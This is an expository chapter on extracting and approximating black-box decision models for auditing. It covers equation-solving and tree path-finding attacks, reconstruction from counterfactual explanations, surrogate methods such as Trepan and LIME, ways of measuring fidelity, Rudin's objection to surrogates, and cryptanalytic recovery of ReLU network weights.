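Tramèr and colleagues tried these methods in 2016, after several companies had begun selling access to models over the internet. They started with the simplest case, two-class logistic regressions, which have the same form as the loan model, and trained them on public datasets. Copying a model by equation solving took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies matched the originals' decisions on every input tested, and their probabilities differed by less than one billionth. At Google's prices, such an attack would have cost less than $0.10. The cost depends on the number of input features, not on how much data the owner used for training, so copying a model can cost much less than training it.

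A logistic regression that chooses among more than two classes has a set of weights for each class. The equations are then no longer linear, but a standard optimiser can find weights that fit them. For a five-class model with 530 unknowns, 265 queries gave a copy that agreed with the original on 99.96% of test cases, and 530 queries raised the agreement to 100%. The same approach gave close copies of small neural networks.

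Amazon's service posed an extra problem because, by default, it divided each numerical input into bins and gave each bin its own weight. To find the edges of the bins, Tramèr and colleagues varied one input at a time until the score jumped. They then left most fields blank, which the service treated as zeros, so each query isolated a single unknown weight. Copying a model that predicted income from census data took 1,485 queries, 149 seconds and $0.15, and the copy matched the original on every input tested. The bins also revealed how the training data was distributed, because each one held an equal share of the records.

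Amazon had not documented all of these steps. Tramèr and colleagues guessed the undocumented ones, extracted a model under each guess, and compared each copy with the original on other inputs. An investigator who does not know what type of model a lender uses can test guesses about the type in the same way, and can reuse one set of queries for every guess.

Extraction was still possible when the scores were hidden, but it took more queries. A version of binary search that Lowd and Meek published in 2005 needed about 2,050 queries on average for the two-class models, 50 times as many as equation solving. Another method trained a copy on some labelled queries, queried the inputs about which the copy was least certain, and retrained it. It needed 827 queries on average to reach 99% agreement.

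When only labels are available, the choice of queries matters a great deal. In *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (2026), attackers trained copies of logistic regressions on labels for randomly chosen inputs. On six of seven datasets, the copies' error fell roughly in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of queries, so halving the error took about four times as many queries.

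### Following the paths of a decision tree

A decision tree sorts applicants by a series of tests, such as whether income is above 30,000. Each path through the tests ends at a leaf, and everyone who reaches the same leaf gets the same output. A small change in an input usually has no effect, so the investigator has no slopes to solve for and must instead find the thresholds at which the output jumps.

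Tramèr and colleagues used the score to tell the leaves apart. Trees often attach a confidence value to each leaf, and if no two leaves share a value, it identifies the leaf. In their example, a tree uses an object's size, from 0 to 100, and its colour. The investigator starts with a red object of size 50. Sizes 0 and 100 lead to two other leaves, so the tree must test size somewhere in between, and binary search finds thresholds at 40 and 60. The investigator then tries the other colours, and each leads to a different leaf. The starting leaf therefore holds red objects with sizes between 40 and 60. The investigator repeats the process from each new leaf until none remain unexplored.

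If the service accepts blank fields, the investigator can work down from the top of the tree instead. A completely blank query stops at the first test and returns the value stored there. The investigator then fills in one field at a time, and the answer changes only for the field that the first test uses. The same procedure then finds the tests below it.

Tramèr and colleagues tried both versions on eight public trees from the company BigML. Results for four of them show what makes a tree hard to recover:

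| Tree | Leaves | Distinct leaf values | Queries without blanks | Agreement on test data | Queries with blanks | Agreement on test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 26 | 25 | 1,722 | 100% | 1,150 | 100% |
| Tax patterns | 318 | 318 | 101,057 | 100% | 29,609 | 100% |
| Steak survey | 193 | 28 | 3,652 | 92.45% | 4,013 | 100% |
| Email spam | 219 | 78 | 42,324 | 87.20% | 21,808 | 99.70% |

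When two neighbouring leaves share the same value, the search can miss the threshold between them. Without blank fields, this left the copies of the steak and spam trees incomplete. The spam copy still matched the original on 100% of inputs drawn evenly from the whole range of possible values. It failed only on realistic emails, so an investigator who tested only random inputs would have thought it perfect.

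They also ran the attack on BigML's live service. They set up the German credit tree as a black box in one account and used another account to extract an exact description of its paths in about ten and a half minutes. They did not try to extract trees from labels alone. They also did not test random forests, whose scores do not identify a single leaf, and suspected that attackers would get only a coarse approximation of such a model.

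### Counterfactual explanations as queries

A lender that refuses Applicant B may explain which changes would have led to an approval. If the explanation describes the smallest such change, it reveals a point on the decision boundary, which would otherwise take a binary search to find. The direction of the change also gives information about the weights, because the shortest path to the boundary depends on them.

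Which change is "smallest" depends on how the lender measures distance. Suppose it counts income in steps of 20,000 and missed payments in steps of one. The loan model's weights are then 0.8 and −0.9 per step. If the lender uses straight-line distance, the shortest route meets the boundary at a right angle, so it changes each input in proportion to its weight. Applicant B would need 0.662 steps more income and 0.745 fewer missed payments, for an income of 53,241 and 1.255 missed payments. These changes are in the ratio 0.8 to −0.9, the same as the weights. The log-odds at the new point are zero, so the investigator can also work out the constant, and therefore learns as much from this one explanation as from two binary searches.

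Otto and colleagues prove that a single counterfactual is enough for any number of inputs if the distance is differentiable. Roughly, a distance is differentiable if the points at a given distance from the applicant form a smooth surface. The investigator also has to know which side of the boundary the lender approves, which a refused applicant already knows.

Explanations reveal less when the distance is polyhedral, meaning that the set of points within a given distance has flat faces and corners. Suppose the lender measures distance by adding up the number of steps by which each input changes. The shortest route to the decision boundary then changes only the input with the most weight per step, which for Applicant B means going from 2 missed payments to 0.67. This shows that a step in missed payments matters more than a step in income, but not how much more. A second explanation, that Applicant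 A would lose the loan at 1.56 missed payments, is enough to work that out. The two boundary points differ by 20,000 in income and 0.89 in missed payments, so one missed payment is again worth 22,500 in income.

Otto and colleagues give a procedure that uses $d+1$ counterfactuals for $d$ inputs. The first counterfactual reveals a direction that leads to the boundary. The investigator uses that direction to pick $d$ starting points whose counterfactuals give independent equations.

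These results assume that every input can take any value and that the lender always returns the exact nearest point. A real lender would have to give a whole number of missed payments, not 1.255, so one explanation would no longer determine the weights. Otto and colleagues also leave out inputs that an applicant cannot change, such as age.

*Cutpurse* notes that gradient explanations are also enough to reconstruct a linear model exactly, because the gradient of a linear score is its list of weights.

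When the model isn't linear, an attacker can train a surrogate on both labels and counterfactuals. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that exploit explanations, Aïvodji and colleagues reached about 93% fidelity on census income data with 1,000 queries, knowing only how each input was distributed separately. A later method, DualCF, also requests the counterfactual of each counterfactual, which gives examples from both sides of the boundary. Neither method guarantees that the surrogate matches the original model on untested inputs.

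### Reconstructing trees and forests with a guarantee

Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, provide such a guarantee for decision trees and for ensembles of trees, including random forests. Their method divides the input space into boxes until the model makes only one decision in each:

1. Start with a list that contains a single box, the whole input space.
2. Take a box from the list and query the model at its centre.
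3. Request the nearest input inside the box that gets a different decision.
4. If there is one, cut the box at the value where the decision changes, and put the pieces on the list.
5. If there is none, record the decision for the whole box.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the list is empty.

Suppose a different lender approves people who earn more than 30,000 and have no more than two missed payments. Incomes run from 0 to 100,000 and missed payments from 0 to 4, and the lender measures each change as a share of that range. The method then takes five rounds:

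| Box | Centre | Decision | Nearest different decision in the box | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| everyone | 50,000, 2 missed | approve | 30,000, 2 missed | cut at an income of 30,000 |
| income up to 30,000 | 15,000, 2 missed | refuse | none | refuse the whole box |
| income above 30,000 | 65,000, 2 missed | approve | 65,000, 3 missed | cut between 2 and 3 missed |
| income above 30,000, 0–2 missed | 65,000, 1 missed | approve | none | approve the whole box |
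| income above 30,000, 3–4 missed | 65,000, 3 missed | refuse | none | refuse the whole box |

The answer "none" guarantees that the box contains no exceptions, not even rare ones that a sample of applicants could miss. Once the list is empty, the investigator knows the decision for every possible input, so the copy is functionally equivalent to the original.

The number of rounds depends on how the thresholds are arranged. If the model has $n$ thresholds in total, even someone who already knew the tree would need at least $2n+1$ rounds to confirm it. In the worst case, every threshold cuts across all the others, and the number of rounds is

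$$2\prod_{i}(s_i+1)-1$$

where $s_i$ is the number of thresholds on input $i$. For ten inputs with five thresholds each, that is 101 rounds at best and about 121 million at worst. Khouna and colleagues prove that no other method that splits the space in this way has a better worst-case guarantee.

Their experiments came out much closer to the best case. They trained random forests on the recidivism data that ProPublica published in its investigation of COMPAS, and recovered all of them with a fidelity of 100%:

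| Trees in the forest | Average number of nodes | Average number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 487 | 74 |
| 25 | 4,569 | 139 |
| 50 | 9,151 | 148 |
| 75 | 5,691 | 95 |
| 100 | 6,855 | 130 |

A forest with thousands of nodes took so few queries because its trees largely repeat each other, and a much smaller single tree can make the same decisions. The dataset probably helped too, since it has only five inputs, three of them yes-or-no. Surrogates trained on 3,000 queries also reached 98% to 100% fidelity on these forests. Khouna and colleagues did not report results for forests on other data, but they tested single trees on datasets with up to 43 inputs. There, their method usually needed far fewer queries than the path-finding method of Tramèr and colleagues, though the difference shrank for large trees on the datasets with the most inputs.

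The method gives an investigator one tree that always makes the same decisions as the forest, but the investigator cannot tell from it how many trees the forest has or how they vote.

The method also depends on an unusually helpful service, one that lets the investigator name any box and returns the exact nearest counterfactual inside it, or a reliable answer that there is none. Until recently, exact answers were slow to compute. *Counterfactual Maps* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2026) reports tests on forests of 100 trees in which an established solver took between 0.6 and 43 seconds per explanation. The paper's own technique took between 1 and 45 milliseconds, after a one-time preparation of at most about nine minutes. A company could therefore offer exact explanations interactively, although most applicants would have no reason to ask about an arbitrary box.

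### Explaining decisions while protecting the model

The more precisely a company explains its decisions, the easier its model is to copy. Most proposed remedies make the company's answers less informative, which also makes them less useful to honest customers.

Rounding the scores is one of the mildest. If the lender rounded its probabilities to whole percentages, the three queries at the start would give a constant of −0.995 and weights of 0.0398 and −0.906, all within 1% of the true values. When Tramèr and colleagues tested logistic regressions with several classes, rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect on the attack. Rounding to two or three weakened it, but it still did much better than an attack that used labels alone. Rounding protects some trees better because it makes more leaves share the same value. For most of the classification trees they tested, rounding to three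 or four decimals severely undermined the attack.

Differential privacy protects individual training records, not the model itself, by adding randomness so that no single record has much influence on the result. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of a useless model that ignores its training data and sets every weight to zero. It reveals nothing about any record, but anyone can extract it by solving equations. *Explanations Leak* (2026) found that differential privacy made it harder to tell whether a person's record was in the training data, but that explaining decisions with counterfactuals could substantially weaken this protection.

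Otto and colleagues suggest that companies use polyhedral distances, or robust counterfactuals, which lie a safety margin beyond the decision boundary so that small errors in the applicant's data do not reverse the decision. If the investigator knows the size of the margin, extraction takes one robust counterfactual and one label under a differentiable distance, or $d+1$ of each under a polyhedral one. For a model with 17 inputs, using both measures raises the number of queries needed from one to 36. The increase may matter if each applicant gets a single explanation, but it hardly slows someone with an account on a prediction service.

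A company could also return counterfactuals that are not quite the nearest. This removes the basis for exact reconstruction, but applicants would then be told to change more than they need to. On one dataset in *Counterfactual Maps*, the changes recommended by a widely used approximate method were on average 4.8 times as large as necessary. Khouna, Emine and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, point out that some people may get nearly minimal recommendations while others get much more demanding ones. Returning inexact counterfactuals may also fail to stop approximate copying. In the 2025 experiments on trees, surrogates trained on inexact counterfactuals were usually better than those trained on exact ones, probably because the inexact ones were more varied.

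In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) compute counterfactuals that guarantee the new decision across a region instead of at one point. This gives an applicant more freedom in how to meet the conditions, and an investigator learns the decision for every input in the region from a single explanation.

Companies can also watch for customers who send unusually many queries. *SoK* argues that this defence becomes less convincing as attacks need fewer queries. A limit of 1,000 queries per customer would have stopped both versions of path-finding on the German credit tree, but not the reconstruction of any forest in the 2025 experiments. No query limit can protect a linear model that can be recovered from one exact explanation.

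## Building a readable approximation and testing it

Exact recovery works when the investigator knows what kind of model the lender uses, or when the lender explains its decisions very precisely. Without either, the investigator can still fit a surrogate to the model's answers. The surrogate is an approximation, so the investigator also has to test how closely it matches the model.

The readable model is usually a decision tree, a rule list or an additive model. A rule list is a series of if-then rules, read from the top until one applies. An additive model has a separate curve for each input and adds up their values. A model that is short in one of these forms may be long in another. An additive model reproduces the loan formula with three numbers, but a tree needs ten leaves just to make the same decisions for applicants with zero to four missed payments, because each number of missed payments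 has its own income threshold. A tree with four leaves perfectly copies the model that outputs yes when exactly one of A and B is present, while the best-fitting additive model returns one half for everyone.

### Trees that generate their own queries

Every split in a tree divides the data, so the lower splits rest on very few examples. After four even splits, a dataset of 303 patients leaves about 19 in each branch. Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, pointed out that someone copying a model doesn't have to accept this, because the model can label as many new cases as they like. Their algorithm, Trepan, copies a neural network as follows:

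1. Query the network on all the training examples and put them in a single leaf.
2. Pick the leaf with the most to gain from a split. The gain is the share of inputs that reach the leaf, multiplied by the share of those inputs that the tree gets wrong.
3. Top up the leaf to at least 1,000 cases. Trepan draws a random value for each input, using the frequencies in the training data, but only from values that satisfy every test on the way to the leaf. It then queries the network on the new cases.
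4. Add the test that best separates the network's answers.
5. Stop splitting a leaf when further queries give 95% confidence that at least 95% of its cases get the same answer. Stop altogether when the tree reaches a size limit, which was 15 tests in the experiments.

A test can also take the form "at least two of these three conditions", which keeps the trees small. Craven and Shavlik compared them with trees that a standard algorithm, C4.5, learned directly from the data:

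| Task | Trepan's fidelity | Tests in tree: Trepan | Tests in tree: C4.5 | Accuracy: network | Accuracy: Trepan | Accuracy: C4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 11.8 | 17.5 | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% |
| Gene promoters | 85.7% | 9.2 | 11.2 | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 92.4% | 10.0 | 155.0 | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% |
| Congressional votes | 95.9% | 11.2 | 20.1 | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% |

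The rule in step 2 favours leaves that receive many inputs. A leaf that receives 40% of inputs and gets 10% of them wrong scores 0.04. A leaf that receives 1% of inputs and gets all of them wrong scores only 0.01, so Trepan may reach its size limit before it splits that leaf.

Trepan also draws each input independently, so it can generate the same impossible people as an unrestricted shuffle. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) reduces this problem by first sorting the training data into overlapping clusters, each with its own average and spread for every input. Suppose 80% of applicants belong to a cluster with incomes around 40,000 (standard deviation 10,000) and 20% to one with incomes around 90,000 (standard deviation 20,000). To generate applicants for the branch "income above 80,000", the algorithm calculates how much of each cluster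 lies in the branch. Almost none of the poorer cluster does, so nearly all the new applicants come from the richer one and have its typical number of missed payments. The algorithm draws directly from the part of the cluster above 80,000. An older method drew applicants from the whole population and discarded those outside the branch. In this example it would discard six draws out of seven, and more at every further split.

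The resulting trees were more faithful than those from CART, another standard algorithm, on all 12 combinations of model and dataset tested. The margin was sometimes small. For a random forest that classified breast tumours, the fidelity score was 0.957, compared with 0.945 for CART, where 1 is perfect.

Bastani and colleagues also prove that, with enough queries, the tree converges to the one their procedure would build with unlimited queries. That tree may still differ from the black box. The procedure is greedy, meaning it picks the best single split at each step and stops if no split helps. In the example with A and B, neither input helps on its own, so even with unlimited queries the procedure would stop at a single leaf, which is right half the time.

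Convergence was slow in practice, too. Among ten trees extracted from one diabetes model with 2,000 queries per split, an average of 52% of corresponding nodes matched between two trees. With 20,000 queries per split, the average was 67%. An auditor who draws a conclusion from a particular split should rerun the extraction to check that the split reappears.

### Explaining one decision at a time

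A surrogate can be much simpler if it only has to work near one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the best-known method of this kind, LIME. To explain the decision on an input $\mathbf{x}$, LIME generates altered versions $\mathbf{z}$ of it, for instance by deleting random words from a text, and queries the model on each. It then looks for the readable model $g$ that minimizes

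$$\sum_{\mathbf{z}} \pi_{\mathbf{x}}(\mathbf{z})\,\big(f(\mathbf{z})-g(\mathbf{z})\big)^2+\Omega(g), \qquad \pi_{\mathbf{x}}(\mathbf{z})=e^{-D(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{z})^2/\sigma^2}$$

The weight $\pi_{\mathbf{x}}$ makes nearby cases count more. A case at distance $\sigma$ has a weight of 0.37, and one at twice that distance has a weight of 0.02. The term $\Omega$ penalizes complexity in $g$, usually by limiting how many inputs it may use. In most applications $g$ is a weighted sum, and the weights in that sum are the explanation.

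LIME can reveal that a model makes correct predictions for bad reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that labeled newsgroup posts as being about Christianity or atheism with 94% accuracy. For one post, the explanation gave large weights to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" came from the message headers, and 99% of the training posts that contained it were about atheism.

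A good local fit can still mislead about the model as a whole. The lender in the earlier example approves people who earn more than 30,000 and have no more than two missed payments. For an applicant who earns 80,000 and has missed two payments, a local surrogate might be fitted to incomes between 60,000 and 100,000. Within that range only missed payments affect the decision, so income gets a weight of zero. That is correct for this applicant, but the lender refuses everyone who earns 30,000 or less, so someone who took the surrogate for the lender's policy would wrongly conclude that income doesn't matter.

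The surrogate may also fit worse near the applicant than it does overall. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, fitted local surrogates around each of 50 points on the decision boundary of a small neural network. The mean squared difference in probability was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.109 close to the points, because only 4.3% of the samples fell there. At the points themselves, the surrogates' probabilities were off by 19 percentage points on average.

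The weights depend on how the investigator samples. Burger first used samples from similar real people to explain 250 predictions of a random forest trained on census data. Drawing a new sample in the same way changed the most important input in 8% of cases. Switching to LIME's own sampling changed it in 90% of cases and made the surrogates less faithful to the forest's predictions for real people. Shuffling the real values hardly affected fidelity but still changed the most important input in 16% to 20% of cases, so good agreement with the model does not show that the weights are the only reasonable ones.

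*Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) catalogues many variants of LIME meant to fix such problems, and notes that fixing one can worsen another. For instance, a tighter neighbourhood can make explanations slower to compute.

### Agreement on what, and on which inputs

Label agreement is the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the model make the same decision. When scores are available, investigators often report R-squared instead:

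$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_n \big(g(\mathbf{x}^n)-f(\mathbf{x}^n)\big)^2}{\sum_n \big(f(\mathbf{x}^n)-\bar f\big)^2}$$

Here $\bar f$ is the model's average output. A value of 1 means a perfect match, 0 means the surrogate does no better than always returning this average, and a negative value means it does worse.

The two measures can rank surrogates in opposite orders. Take four equally common applicants, one for each combination of income (40,000 or 80,000) and missed payments (none or two), and two surrogates for the loan model:

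| Surrogate | Label agreement | R² in probabilities | R² in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan formula with every number doubled | 100% | 0.77 | −0.17 |
| Loan formula with 0.45 subtracted from the log-odds | 75% | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The doubled formula reproduces every decision but gets every score wrong. The other surrogate's scores are more accurate, but it refuses the applicant with an income of 80,000 and two missed payments, whom the lender approves. Label agreement matters for predicting decisions, and R² matters for estimating how far an applicant is from approval. Some papers use "fidelity" for neither measure; *ExplainReduce* (2025), for example, defines it as an error, so lower is better.

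When one decision is rare, even a poor surrogate can have high label agreement. If a lender approves 98% of applicants, a surrogate that approves everyone has 98% agreement. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance, and gives this surrogate a score of zero. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) requires a kappa of at least 0.8 as one of four criteria for a faithful surrogate. Another criterion, which outsiders can't check, is that the surrogate still matches the model after researchers disable the parts of the model that the surrogate leaves out.

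A surrogate with a high R² can still be badly wrong about a single case. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) proves that R² can be arbitrarily close to 1 even when the surrogate's top-ranked candidate is the worst possible one. This can happen because R² depends on average error, which one candidate among thousands barely affects. An auditor who uses a surrogate to find the applicant the model treats most harshly should therefore query the original model about that applicant.

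A surrogate can also have a high R² but miss what makes the model useful. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) found surrogates that matched a neural network closely but predicted the real outcomes less well than simple linear models trained on the data. They had missed the small part of the network's behaviour that made the network better than a simple model.

All these figures depend on the test inputs. The copied spam tree, for example, failed only on realistic emails. The inputs used for fitting also matter. In *NeuroRule*, Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) fitted rules to neural networks trained on three medical datasets. When they fitted the rules using random values within the same ranges instead of real patients, the rules were less accurate on typical patients in all nine comparisons, by 0.7 to 7.5 percentage points. They suggest that the networks behave erratically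 where they had little training data, and that the rules used up their limited length imitating this.

### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a surrogate disagrees with the model on a share $q$ of the inputs from some distribution. The probability that $n$ independent random inputs from that distribution reveal no disagreement is

$$(1-q)^n$$

If the true disagreement rate $q$ is 0.1%, the chance of finding no disagreement in $n$ = 3,000 random inputs is about 5%. An investigator who finds none can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.1%. In general the limit is about $3/n$, so it is 1% for 300 inputs with no disagreement and 0.01% for 30,000. A single disagreement among 3,000 inputs raises the limit from 0.1% to 0.16%.

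The calculation assumes that the investigator finished the surrogate before drawing the test inputs. An investigator who repairs the surrogate after finding a disagreement needs new inputs for the next test. Trying many surrogates and keeping one that passes also invalidates the result. Among 20 surrogates that each disagree with the model on 0.1% of inputs, one will pass by luck on average.

The limit applies to the distribution as a whole, not to each group within it. Suppose 1,000 of a lender's 100,000 applicants are self-employed, and the lender refuses all 1,000. A surrogate that lacks this rule might approve all of them and still agree with the lender on the other 99,000 applicants.

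This happens because overall disagreement is an average of the groups' disagreement rates, weighted by their size:

$$D = \sum_k s_k D_k$$

Here $s_k$ is the share of inputs in group $k$ and $D_k$ is the rate within that group. With an overall rate of 0.1%, the surrogate could be wrong about 10% of a group that makes up 1% of applicants, or about everyone in a group that makes up 0.1%.

The remedy is to test the group directly. If the approximation and the model agree on 300 randomly chosen self-employed applicants, the disagreement rate among the self-employed is below 1% with 95% confidence. A random sample of all applicants would need about 30,000 people to include 300 who are self-employed. But the investigator has to think of the group first, and a rule that depends on an unexpected combination of inputs may affect a group that nobody would think to test. *Context-Adaptive Inference*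 (2026) recommends reporting what share of test cases a local surrogate fits acceptably and flagging the regions where a global surrogate is unreliable.

### Length against fidelity

A longer surrogate can follow the model more closely, but it is harder to read. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), surrogates written by a language model differed from the original models' log-odds by 0.126 on average, compared with 0.186 for an analyst's. Near a probability of one half, these errors are about 3 and 5 percentage points. But the language model's surrogates had a median of 128 terms, compared with 42 for the analyst's.

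The most faithful surrogate may be no easier to read than the original. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) tried four ways of approximating a language model that grades students' writing. Random forests did best, with an R² between 0.81 and 0.95, but a random forest is itself a black box. Summaries based on theories of writing reached only moderate values. Single decision trees also become unwieldy when they cover a whole model. *ReasonX* (2026) found that the number of leaves in global surrogate trees grew exponentially with their depth, while local trees stayed much smaller and still had high fidelity.

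Much of a surrogate's length can nevertheless be unnecessary. Kodavanti and colleagues evolved rules by random variation and selection, first rewarding only agreement with the network and then also rewarding brevity. The table shows averages over ten runs, for networks trained on the middle 80% of each dataset:

| Data | Conditions: no reward for brevity | Conditions: with reward | Accuracy: no reward for brevity | Accuracy: with reward | Accuracy: network |
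|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 38.6 | 1.5 | 94.7% | 94.7% | 100% |
| Heart disease | 132.4 | 7.0 | 90.0% | 89.3% | 88.8% |
| Diabetes | 102.9 | 5.8 | 72.0% | 72.4% | 74.9% |

These figures measure accuracy against the true diagnoses, not fidelity to the network. For breast cancer the two are the same because the network made no mistakes, so one or two conditions were enough to match it on about 95% of cases. For diabetes, the similar accuracies do not show that the rules copy the network, because two models that are right 72.4% and 74.9% of the time could in principle disagree on more than half of all patients.

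Better components can make a surrogate both shorter and more faithful. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) studied models that classify items in a network, such as papers linked by citations. It built rules from small sets of facts, where each set is sufficient for a classification. On one citation dataset, 77 such rules reached 90.7% fidelity, while an earlier method needed 318 rules to reach 78.6%.

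Length is also an imperfect measure of readability. Bastani and colleagues gave 46 graduate students questions about a tree with 31 nodes and a much shorter rule list for the same diabetes model. The students did at least as well with the tree. When asked which parts of the surrogate applied to certain patients, 91% answered correctly with the tree but only 65% with the rule list, because each rule applies only if none of the earlier ones do.

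### Rudin's objection

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, people should use interpretable models from the start instead of building surrogates. She writes that "explanations must be wrong" because a perfectly faithful explanation would equal the original model, which would make the original unnecessary.

She also warns that a surrogate can match a model's predictions while using different inputs. In American data on reoffending, age and criminal history correlate with race, so a surrogate that uses race may closely match a model that does not use it. Rudin thinks ProPublica's journalists may have made this mistake when they approximated COMPAS. She would rather call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" than explanations.

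Rudin's premise that a surrogate must be wrong somewhere has exceptions. Khouna and colleagues recovered single trees that make exactly the same decisions as whole forests. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), Vidal and Schiffer showed in 2020 that any random forest can be converted into a functionally equivalent tree of the smallest possible size. Rudin anticipates such cases and says the original model was interpretable all along. But nobody could have read those forests before the conversion, and the smallest equivalent tree may still be too large to read. If that tree is small enough to read, her practical advice still applies, since the owner may as well use it instead of the forest.

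Bastani and colleagues say that using an interpretable model often requires sacrificing accuracy, but Rudin calls a necessary trade-off a myth, at least for data with meaningful inputs. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Interpreting the models helped her team find errors in the data, which led to larger improvements.

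Other results are mixed, so the loss of accuracy has to be measured for each application. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, networks were 3 to 13.5 percentage points more accurate than trees trained directly on the data, though Rudin objects to judging interpretable models by such old algorithms. Kodavanti and colleagues also evolved short rules from the medical data without copying a network. On typical patients, the networks were more accurate than these rules by 4.7 points for breast cancer, 2.2 for diabetes and 0.1 for heart disease. On patients with extreme values, which the networks had not seen in training, the rules were more accurate on all three datasets.

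An outsider investigating a lender's existing model can't choose a different one, but can still use a surrogate to find leads and check them against the original. Bastani and colleagues found an odd branch in the tree they extracted from the diabetes model. It classified patients over 50 with high cholesterol as low risk if they also had nail fungus or any of several other unrelated conditions. A physician suggested that these patients had probably seen a doctor recently and received advice on preventing diabetes. Patients with no such diagnosis may not have known they were at risk.

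Bastani and colleagues confirmed the pattern in both the original forest and the data, so the finding did not depend on the surrogate's overall fidelity. If a surrogate uses race, investigators could similarly check it against the original model by sending queries that differ only in race, provided they can query the model and it accepts race as an input.

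## Recovering the weights of a neural network

A surrogate only approximates a neural network, but for one common kind of network, an investigator with enough queries can recover the weights themselves, apart from differences that never affect an output. Most of the methods come from cryptographers, who noticed that a neural network resembles a cipher because both alternate secret linear steps with simple, publicly known non-linear ones. To attack either one, they send inputs that differ slightly and compare the outputs.

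The methods work on networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a neuron with one input computes max(0, 2x − 3). Its output is zero until x reaches 1.5, then rises with a slope of 2, which is the weight. The sum is zero at x = 1.5, where the slope changes, so the bias must be −2 × 1.5 = −3.

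A network of such neurons is piecewise linear. Between kinks, each neuron is either off and outputs zero, or on and passes its sum along unchanged, so the network's output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, like the loan formula. When a neuron switches on or off, a different weighted sum applies. A network can have far too many of these linear regions to solve one by one, but the kinks between them all come from the same neurons, so recovering the neurons is enough.

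### A network with two neurons

Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a very small network:

$$\text{log-odds} = 0.5\max(0,\;2x_1-3x_2-4)+\max(0,\;x_1-x_2-1)-3$$

Here $x_1$ is income in tens of thousands and $x_2$ is the number of missed payments, which for this example can take fractional values. Call the neurons P and Q, in the order in which they appear. An investigator with score access first looks for kinks, for instance by varying the income of an applicant with two missed payments:

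| Income | 20,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 | 50,000 | 60,000 | 70,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −3 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 3 |

The slope changes from 0 to 1 at 30,000 and from 1 to 2 at 50,000. If the slopes at the two ends of an interval differ, there is a kink in between, and a binary search can isolate it. The kink is where the straight pieces on either side meet when extended, so no query has to land on it.

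Next, the investigator measures the slope in each input on both sides of the kink at 50,000:

| | Slope in income | Slope in missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Just below the kink | 1 | −1 |
| Just above the kink | 2 | −2.5 |
| Difference | 1 | −1.5 |

Neuron Q is on throughout, so its contribution cancels in the difference. The rest comes from neuron P, whose weights must be in the ratio 1 to −1.5. At the kink, P's weighted inputs and bias add up to zero. The weighted inputs total 1 × 5 − 1.5 × 2 = 2, so the bias is −2 on the same scale. Cryptographers call the result the neuron's signature.

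A signature does not show on which side of the kink the neuron is on. For any number $z$,

$$\max(0,z) = z+\max(0,-z)$$

so a neuron with all its signs reversed produces exactly the same kink if the rest of the network supplies the straight line $z$. To find the sign, the investigator looks for a change that affects P but not Q. The kink at 30,000 shows that Q's weights are in the ratio 1 to −1, so Q's sum stays the same if income rises by 1,000 and missed payments by 0.1. From P's kink, raising both by these amounts leaves the log-odds unchanged, while lowering both raises the log-odds by 0.05. P is therefore on when both are lower. This is the side on which $x_1-1.5x_2-2$ is positive, so the signature already has the right sign.

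Once the investigator has both neurons, they can calculate the neurons' outputs for any applicant. The log-odds are a linear function of those outputs, so three more queries and the equations for a linear model complete the copy:

$$\text{log-odds} = \max(0,\;x_1-1.5x_2-2)+\max(0,\;x_1-x_2-1)-3$$

### Order and scale

The copy's numbers for neuron P are half of the original's, and it multiplies P's output by 1 where the original multiplies it by 0.5. These differences cancel out for every applicant, so queries cannot distinguish the formulas. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab et al., 2023) lists other changes that queries cannot detect. An owner can reorder the neurons in a layer, merge two identical neurons, or delete a neuron whose output the next layer multiplies by zero.

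An investigator can build a functionally equivalent copy without knowing the neurons' original order or the original scale of their weights and biases. The investigator does need each neuron's sign, because multiplying its weights and bias by a negative number changes which inputs turn it on. Even a complete set of weights may leave the reasons for a decision unclear.

### Working through the layers

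Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, extended the method to networks with several hidden layers, which are the layers of neurons between the inputs and the output:

1. Search along random lines for kinks, which may come from neurons in any layer.
2. Work out a signature at each kink as if it came from the first layer. Kinks from the same first-layer neuron give the same signature, while kinks from deeper neurons give results that look random. Keep the signatures that recur.
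3. Find the sign of each neuron in the layer.
4. Calculate the layer's outputs, treat them as the inputs of a shorter network, and start again with the next layer.

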